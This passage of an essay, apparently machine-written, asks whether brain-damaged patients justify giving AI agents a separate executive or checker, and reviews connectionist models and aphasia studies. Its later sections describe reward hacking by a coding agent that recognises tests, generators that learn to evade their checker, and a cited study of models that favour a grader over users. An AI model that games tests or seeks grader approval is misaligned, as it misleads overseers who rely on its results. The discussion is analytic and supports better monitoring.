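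The argument also relies only on patients who keep knowledge and lose control, which is a single dissociation. Carrying out a long plan is harder than stating a fact, so almost any damage might affect planning first. Defenders can strengthen the argument with a double dissociation by adding patients with semantic dementia, a disease that mainly shrinks the front of the temporal lobes. These patients gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects, but in the early stages they can often still plan and solve problems.

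### Double dissociations in a single network

The philosopher Martin Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that when researchers infer separate parts from a double dissociation, they are choosing the best explanation of the patients' performance, and other explanations remain possible. Neural network models have widened the range of possible explanations.

The best-known example concerns reading. People with deep dyslexia, which follows brain damage, make errors of meaning such as reading "forest" as "tree". They usually read concrete words like "rope" better than abstract words like "role". One patient, known as CAV, read abstract words better. On the usual reasoning, these patients suggest that the brain handles concrete and abstract words in separate parts.

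In 1995 David Plaut tested that reasoning by damaging a network that had learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that damage to one set of connections mostly hurt the network's performance on abstract words, while damage to another mostly hurt its performance on concrete words. But when Plaut removed connections at random from either set, some damaged copies of the network did worse on abstract words and others did worse on concrete ones.

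Plaut's network had several layers, which might have acted as separate parts, so Malharin and colleagues built a simpler one. It has 51 units for letters and 113 for features of meaning, such as "made of wood" or "relates to money". One set of connections runs from the letter units to the meaning units, and another links the meaning units to one another. The network learned 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, and the concrete words had more features each. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* had earlier used this idea to reproduce the usual advantage for concrete words.

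The researchers trained ten versions of the network and made ten copies of each, which gave them 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections in one of the two sets. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

To see how this can happen, suppose four connections, A to D, each carry some signal for both "rope" and "role". The network can read a word if at least 60 units of that word's signal remain. Connection A carries 45 units for "rope" and 10 for "role", while D carries 10 for "rope" and 45 for "role". B and C carry the rest.

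| Connection lost | Signal left for "rope" | Signal left for "role" | Words the network can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | Both |
| A | 55 | 90 | "role" |
| D | 90 | 55 | "rope" |

The two damaged networks form a double dissociation, although neither word has a connection of its own. The connection that happened to be lost determines which word is impaired.

Chance matters less in a large network, because losing many small contributions affects both kinds of word about equally. Chater and a colleague argued in 1995 that once modellers rule out these effects of small networks, a network without specialised parts produces only single dissociations. Malharin and colleagues' network is tiny compared with a brain. Their simulated patients also did badly on both kinds of word, though worse on one, which is a weaker pattern than one ability failing while the other stays normal.

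By contrast, damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. These connections had apparently specialised in keeping concrete meanings apart, although nobody had designed them to. Training alone can therefore produce a division of labour. This gives some support to people who infer specialised parts from patients, but it also means an engineer doesn't always have to add such parts by hand.

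Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable guide to the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case together with other evidence. Such evidence exists for knowledge and control, since the diseases that impair knowledge tend to affect different brain regions from those that impair control. It is therefore reasonable to think that the two depend on partly different tissue, but this doesn't show what the frontal tissue does or whether it works as a supervisor.

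### Perseveration without a supervisor

*A Production System Model of Cognitive Impairments Following Frontal Lobe Damage* (Kimberg and Farah, 1992) reproduced several frontal symptoms in a computer model with no central executive. The model consists of IF-THEN rules, such as "if there is a card, sort it by colour", and applies whichever rule is most active. A rule gains activation from recent use, random noise, and associations between the current goal and what the model is dealing with.

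Kimberg and Farah weakened all these associations to imitate frontal damage. They left the goals themselves intact, along with the model's perception, knowledge and possible actions. The table shows how often the model then made perseverative errors, wrongly using the same rule as on the previous trial.

| Task (1,000 trials each) | No damage | Associations weakened by 50% | Weakened by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
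| Card sorting | 4 | 58 | 282 |
| Naming ink colours (Stroop) | 1 | 56 | 245 |
| Series of movements | 0 | 54 | 367 |

An example with invented numbers shows why the errors take this form. Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape and the examiner has said "incorrect". Sorting by shape now gets 50 units of activation from the goal, while sorting by colour has 20 units left from recent use, so the model sorts by shape. If damage halves the support from the goal, shape still has the higher activation, at 25 units, but a little noise can reverse the result. If damage removes 80 percent of the support, shape has only 10 units and the model keeps sorting by colour.

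The model still uses the word "incorrect" to cross colour off its list of possible rules, but the list has too little influence on the next choice. No inhibitor or supervisor has failed here. A critic that repeats "incorrect" would add nothing for a patient or a machine with this fault. The remedy would be to give the goal more weight.

The same damage also impaired the model's memory for where it had learned something, but hardly affected its ability to recognise what it had learned. Some frontal patients show the same pattern. But if one kind of damage harms all these tasks, every frontal patient should fail all of them, and many don't. Kimberg and Farah reply that different frontal areas may do the same job for different kinds of information. That is plausible, though it makes the theory harder to test. A defender of a separate executive could also say that linking goals to the current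 situation is what an executive does. The dispute would then be partly about words, but AI designers would still have to choose between adding a checker and strengthening the goal.

J. Bruce Morton and Yuko Munakata proposed another explanation in 2002, using a neural network that simulates young children's behaviour. Most three-year-olds can sort cards by colour, but when an adult asks them to sort by shape instead, they keep sorting by colour. They often answer "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" correctly and then put a truck in the wrong place.

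In Morton and Munakata's network, practice with the first rule, sorting by colour, strengthens the connections that produce it. The new rule exists only as activity that the network must sustain. Weak activity is enough to answer a question about the new rule, because nothing in the question favours colour. But when a red truck appears, its colour triggers the practised response, which overrides the weakly active new rule. The network switches successfully when the connections that keep the new rule active are made stronger, to represent an older child.

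On this account, stating a rule and following it draw on the same weak activity, but stating it is the easier test. A question that includes the conflict between color and shape, such as "Where do the red trucks go in the shape game?", should therefore be harder. Munakata and a colleague found in 2001 that children did about as badly on such questions as on the sorting itself. An AI agent that condemns an action in a separate conversation may likewise be answering an easier question than the one it faces during a task.

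In Morton and Munakata's network, a distinct group of units representing the prefrontal cortex keeps the current rule active, and the network needs no separate part to suppress responses. It is therefore evidence against a separate controller of the suppressing kind, but is compatible with one that maintains the goal.

### A network that makes coffee

In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2002) challenged the intuition that behaviour with many steps needs a plan and a component to hold it. Their network learned to make instant coffee and tea. At each step, it receives what it would see and hold, and it produces the next action. No unit stands for "add sugar" or "make coffee". A single layer of 50 units, which also receives its own previous state, keeps track of which drink is being made and what has already gone into the cup.

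Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to that layer. With a little noise, the network made mistakes like those of a distracted person, mostly between one part of the task and the next. It sometimes added sugar a second time, because the state of the layer after adding cream is almost the same whether or not the sugar is already in, and a small disturbance can turn one state into the other. It also put cream in tea, which it had never learned to do. The odds of this mistake were 0.02 when training had included five times as much tea as coffee, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common.

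With more noise, the behaviour broke into fragments, as it does in patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who can no longer carry out the steps of everyday tasks in order. The share of actions that belonged to no completed part of the task rose from 1 percent at a low level of noise to 58 percent at the highest.

The network's behavior also led to a prediction that nobody had built into it. An interruption midway through a part of the task, such as adding cream, should cause more mistakes at the next transition than an interruption near the end of that part. Botvinick and Bylsma interrupted people as they repeatedly made coffee, and the prediction held.

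Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's earlier model, published in 2000, is closer to Norman and Shallice's theory. It has a unit for making coffee, units below it for adding sugar or milk, and others for single actions such as tearing open a packet. Botvinick and Plaut objected that this model needs different faults to produce different errors. Weak influence from the higher units causes omissions, while weak inhibition between neighbouring units causes perseveration. Without extra mechanisms, the model also failed to reproduce the error of repeating a whole part of the task after doing something else.

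They gave the example of a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. If a model of the waiter has one unit for adding sugar, it can't vary the amount. If it has three units, nothing in the model reflects that they are versions of the same routine. In a single network, the three routines can share most of their structure and differ where they need to.

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with arguments and further simulations, concluding that flexible human behaviour requires explicit goals and schemas that cause actions. If the sugar bowl is empty, for instance, a person whose goal is to sweeten the coffee can look for honey, while a system that has only learned which action usually follows which may not find a substitute. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are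 Made On*, answered that these criticisms concerned details of their program rather than weaknesses in the theory.

Other researchers have sided partly with Cooper and Shallice. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances and their choices depended on more than how often actions had occurred together. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also describes the coffee network as lacking goals, but suggests that reinforcement learning could supply them. If so, the network failed because of how it learned, not because it was a single network.

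Both sides can cite language models. They are single networks, and they can easily suggest honey. But their goals are usually written out in the prompt, and Cooper and Shallice said an explicit goal was the missing element.

Comparing how well models imitate people may never settle the dispute. Fox and colleagues, including Cooper, compared several kinds of decision model and found that very different ones could reproduce people's behaviour about equally well. The coffee dispute also concerns routine action, which needs no supervisor in Norman and Shallice's theory. The network shows that a system can keep its place in a task, and lose it much as people do, without separate parts for its plans, but it does not show how people solve a new problem or resist temptation.

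### Models that never lost anything

A patient with frontal damage has lost part of a system that developed as a whole. The rest of the brain developed in reliance on the frontal lobes, so it had little need to take on their functions. A language model built without a separate executive module has not lost a part it depended on, and training pushes the whole network to do whatever the task rewards. It may therefore learn executive control without a separate module.

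Tian and colleagues argue that because language models have no distinct executive part, they lack executive control. But a network's ability to control its actions depends on what it has learned as well as on how its designers divided it up. Reasoning models learn to do some self-checking with the same weights that produce their answers. Ordinary models seem to have some of this ability too, since Tsui greatly reduced their blind spot for their own errors by adding the word "Wait" after an error, without further training. Loops and pointless rechecking show that this self-checking is unreliable, but that is better evidence that models have partly learned the skill than that they lack a part needed for it.

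Failing at long tasks doesn't show that an executive is missing either. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it will complete the task about 90 percent of the time. A fairly small improvement in ordinary skill can therefore look like a sudden ability to plan. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are like patients who can't carry out a plan. Most of these agents do run inside a program that stores files and runs tests, so Tian and colleagues could fairly answer that the program explains some of the agents' success.

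### Comparing models with aphasic brains

Two studies have compared language models directly with people who have aphasia. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) noted that chatbots can be fluent and wrong, a little like people with Wernicke's aphasia, and asked whether activity inside the models also resembles activity in these people's brains.

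Their method treats activity as a ball rolling over a landscape of valleys, where each valley is a pattern that tends to persist. They measured how long the ball stays in each valley and how often it moves between each pair. They summarised how unequal these numbers are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With four valleys, the coefficient is 0 if the ball spends equal time in each, and 0.72 if it spends 97 percent of its time in one and 1 percent in each of the others.

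The researchers applied this analysis to brain scans taken at rest from 234 people with aphasia, 15 stroke patients without aphasia, and 63 healthy people. In people with "receptive" aphasia, the movements between valleys were unusually unequal. In people with "expressive" aphasia, the time spent in each valley was unusually equal. Four language models (ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.1 and a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3) had high coefficients on both measures, which placed them nearest to Wernicke's aphasia.

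Only six of the patients had Wernicke's aphasia, so the lack of a significant difference between them and GPT-2 is weak evidence that the two are alike. The other 46 people in the receptive group had conduction aphasia, in which the main problem is repeating words and comprehension is usually fairly good. The models were mostly small and old, and their valleys were deeper than those of any group of people. The comparison also assumes that a resting brain and a network that has just processed random input are in equivalent states. Running the same analysis on networks with random weights would help, because if they scored like the trained models, the result would be weak evidence about language.

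Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They add that a chatbot's false statements may come from poor training data, whereas aphasia comes from brain damage, and that the speech of people with Wernicke's aphasia is less coherent than a model's text. Watanabe says, "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage," in *A similarity between language models and aphasia points to diagnoses for both*, a press release from his research centre, IRCN.

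Even if the likeness to Wernicke's aphasia is real, it doesn't support the argument for a separate executive. Wernicke's aphasia usually follows damage further back in the left hemisphere and impairs the understanding of language. Tian and colleagues' argument requires models to resemble people who understand well but can't control what they do.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, made a more precise comparison between 88 people with aphasia after a stroke and LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures. The patients and the model named the same 175 pictures. The researchers added random noise to the model's weights, one layer at a time and at many strengths, and collected about 37 million answers.

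Before looking at the patients' data, the researchers predicted that the likeness between LLaVA and the patients would not extend to errors that depend on sound, which should occur on different pictures in each. People naming a picture find a word that fits the meaning and then put its sounds together. LLaVA also selects words by meaning, but it writes its answer in pieces of text and has no stage that deals with sounds. For each kind of response, the researchers correlated how often the patients gave it for each picture with how often the model did.

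| Kind of response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "spoon" | 0.44 |
| No response | Silence | 0.42 |
| Word similar in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Nonword that sounds similar | "cag" | 0.35 |
| Word similar in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Word similar only in sound | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Invented word with no similarity | "flimmy" | 0.08 |

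The correct answer and five of the seven kinds of error matched significantly. The last two kinds of error in the table, which the researchers had assigned to the sound stage, did not.

This result supports a prediction that could easily have failed, but the boundary between errors that match and errors that don't is less clear than it looks. Nonwords such as "cag" also depend on sound, yet they did match. Yang and colleagues made no firm prediction about nonwords and now suggest that pictures with weakly represented meanings produce them in people and garbled output in the model. When they analysed the layers individually, the correlation for words like "mat" reached 0.27 in one of the 40.

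Some of the matches may also occur only because certain pictures are hard. A stethoscope is difficult for both the patients and the model, so both will make more errors on it, whatever the cause. Excluding silence, the patients and the model never had the same most common error on a picture. The result for each kind of error also comes from only one model. For four smaller models, the difficulty of the pictures correlated with their difficulty for the patients at 0.21 to 0.27, but the study does not settle whether these models also match the patients on each kind of error.

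The most important result for the argument about executives is that, without any noise, the model's correct answers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the patients'. The model came to resemble the patients when the researchers disturbed it, and the resemblance was in finding words, not controlling actions. Roll and colleagues' lesioned models, which had to do more than name pictures, resembled patients much less.

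### A checker with its own errors and incentives

Even if every claim about patients were true, together they would show only that removing a controller harms a system that had always relied on it. They would not show whether adding a controller to a different system helps more than training that system better. Mondal and colleagues' planner benefited from its Monitor, but not because the Monitor had separate weights.

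A better reason to separate the checker from the generator comes from engineering and doesn't depend on evidence from patients with brain damage. A checker helps most when it doesn't share the generator's mistakes and isn't rewarded for letting them through. For the same reason, companies don't let even honest, well-organised employees approve their own expense claims.

Developers train many generators with rewards, and those rewards can bias a generator's review of its own work. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It can write a good program or one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the agent also reviews its own work and the same reward shapes the review, training favours reviews that approve programs that do this. A checker with different training isn't under that pressure. Patients offer no real counterpart to this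 problem, since a person's frontal lobes and the rest of the brain don't get separate rewards.

A generator and its checker can gradually become less separate if the checker's verdict is used as the generator's reward. In a hypothetical example, a generator gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and the checker catches 95 of them. Training then rewards every answer the checker passes, including the 5 wrong ones it missed.

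| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 5 |
| After training | 5 | 15 |

The generator now makes 20 mistakes instead of 100, but the checker misses 15 of them, up from 5 before. The checker hasn't changed. Training has removed most of the mistakes it can detect and made the ones it misses more common.

A generator may even learn to seek the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more.

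Because all the versions came from the same run, differences between unrelated models can't explain the trend. But the researchers had planted the beliefs, and released models also receive safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure how often released models behave this way. It does give developers a reason to keep at least one checker out of training and use it only for monitoring. A separate executive like the one Tian and colleagues describe would need the same protection if developers also used its verdicts to train the agent.

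### Patients as a source of designs to test

The analogy can be defended well without claiming that patients prove anything about machines. Tian and colleagues call it functional, not anatomical, and base it only on the difference between knowledge and control. The human brain is the best-studied system that pursues goals over hours and years. A century of work with patients has produced a catalogue of ways this can go wrong, some of which engineers might not think of. A person can miss an error, notice it but be unable to stop, or forget a goal until something reminds them of it. An idea from this catalogue is worth trying if it leads to a test, even if the brain turns out to work differently.

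The rival explanations of patients are useful here because they recommend different designs.

| If the agent's problem is that... | The remedy to try | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing biases its choices when habit is strong | A part that changes the odds of each action beforehand | It prevents errors that later checking only reports |
| Its goal has too little weight, as in Kimberg and Farah's model | Training that gives the goal more influence | Adding a checker afterwards helps little |
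| Its goal fades, as in Morton and Munakata's network | Repeating the goal at intervals | Errors fall after each reminder and then return |
| It doesn't notice its errors | A checker that reports them | The agent corrects most errors once it hears of them |

For some designs, engineers would probably have thought of reminders and checkers without the analogy, and the names of brain regions probably add only prestige. But the clinical cases also help to interpret failures. The card sorters repeated a choice that the examiner had just called incorrect. When an agent likewise repeats an error that a checker has reported, the missing part may not be the detector.

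The comparison by Yang and colleagues is a good pattern to follow because they specified in advance where the likeness between patients and model should stop. Tian and colleagues could do the same for their executive by comparing three versions of an agent, all given the same information and amount of computing. The first would learn to check itself in its own weights, the second would call the same model again as a checker, and the third would use a checker with different weights and training. If separation matters, the third version should complete more long tasks than the first, with the largest advantage for small models. If the first does just as well, the agent needed better training rather than a separate checker.
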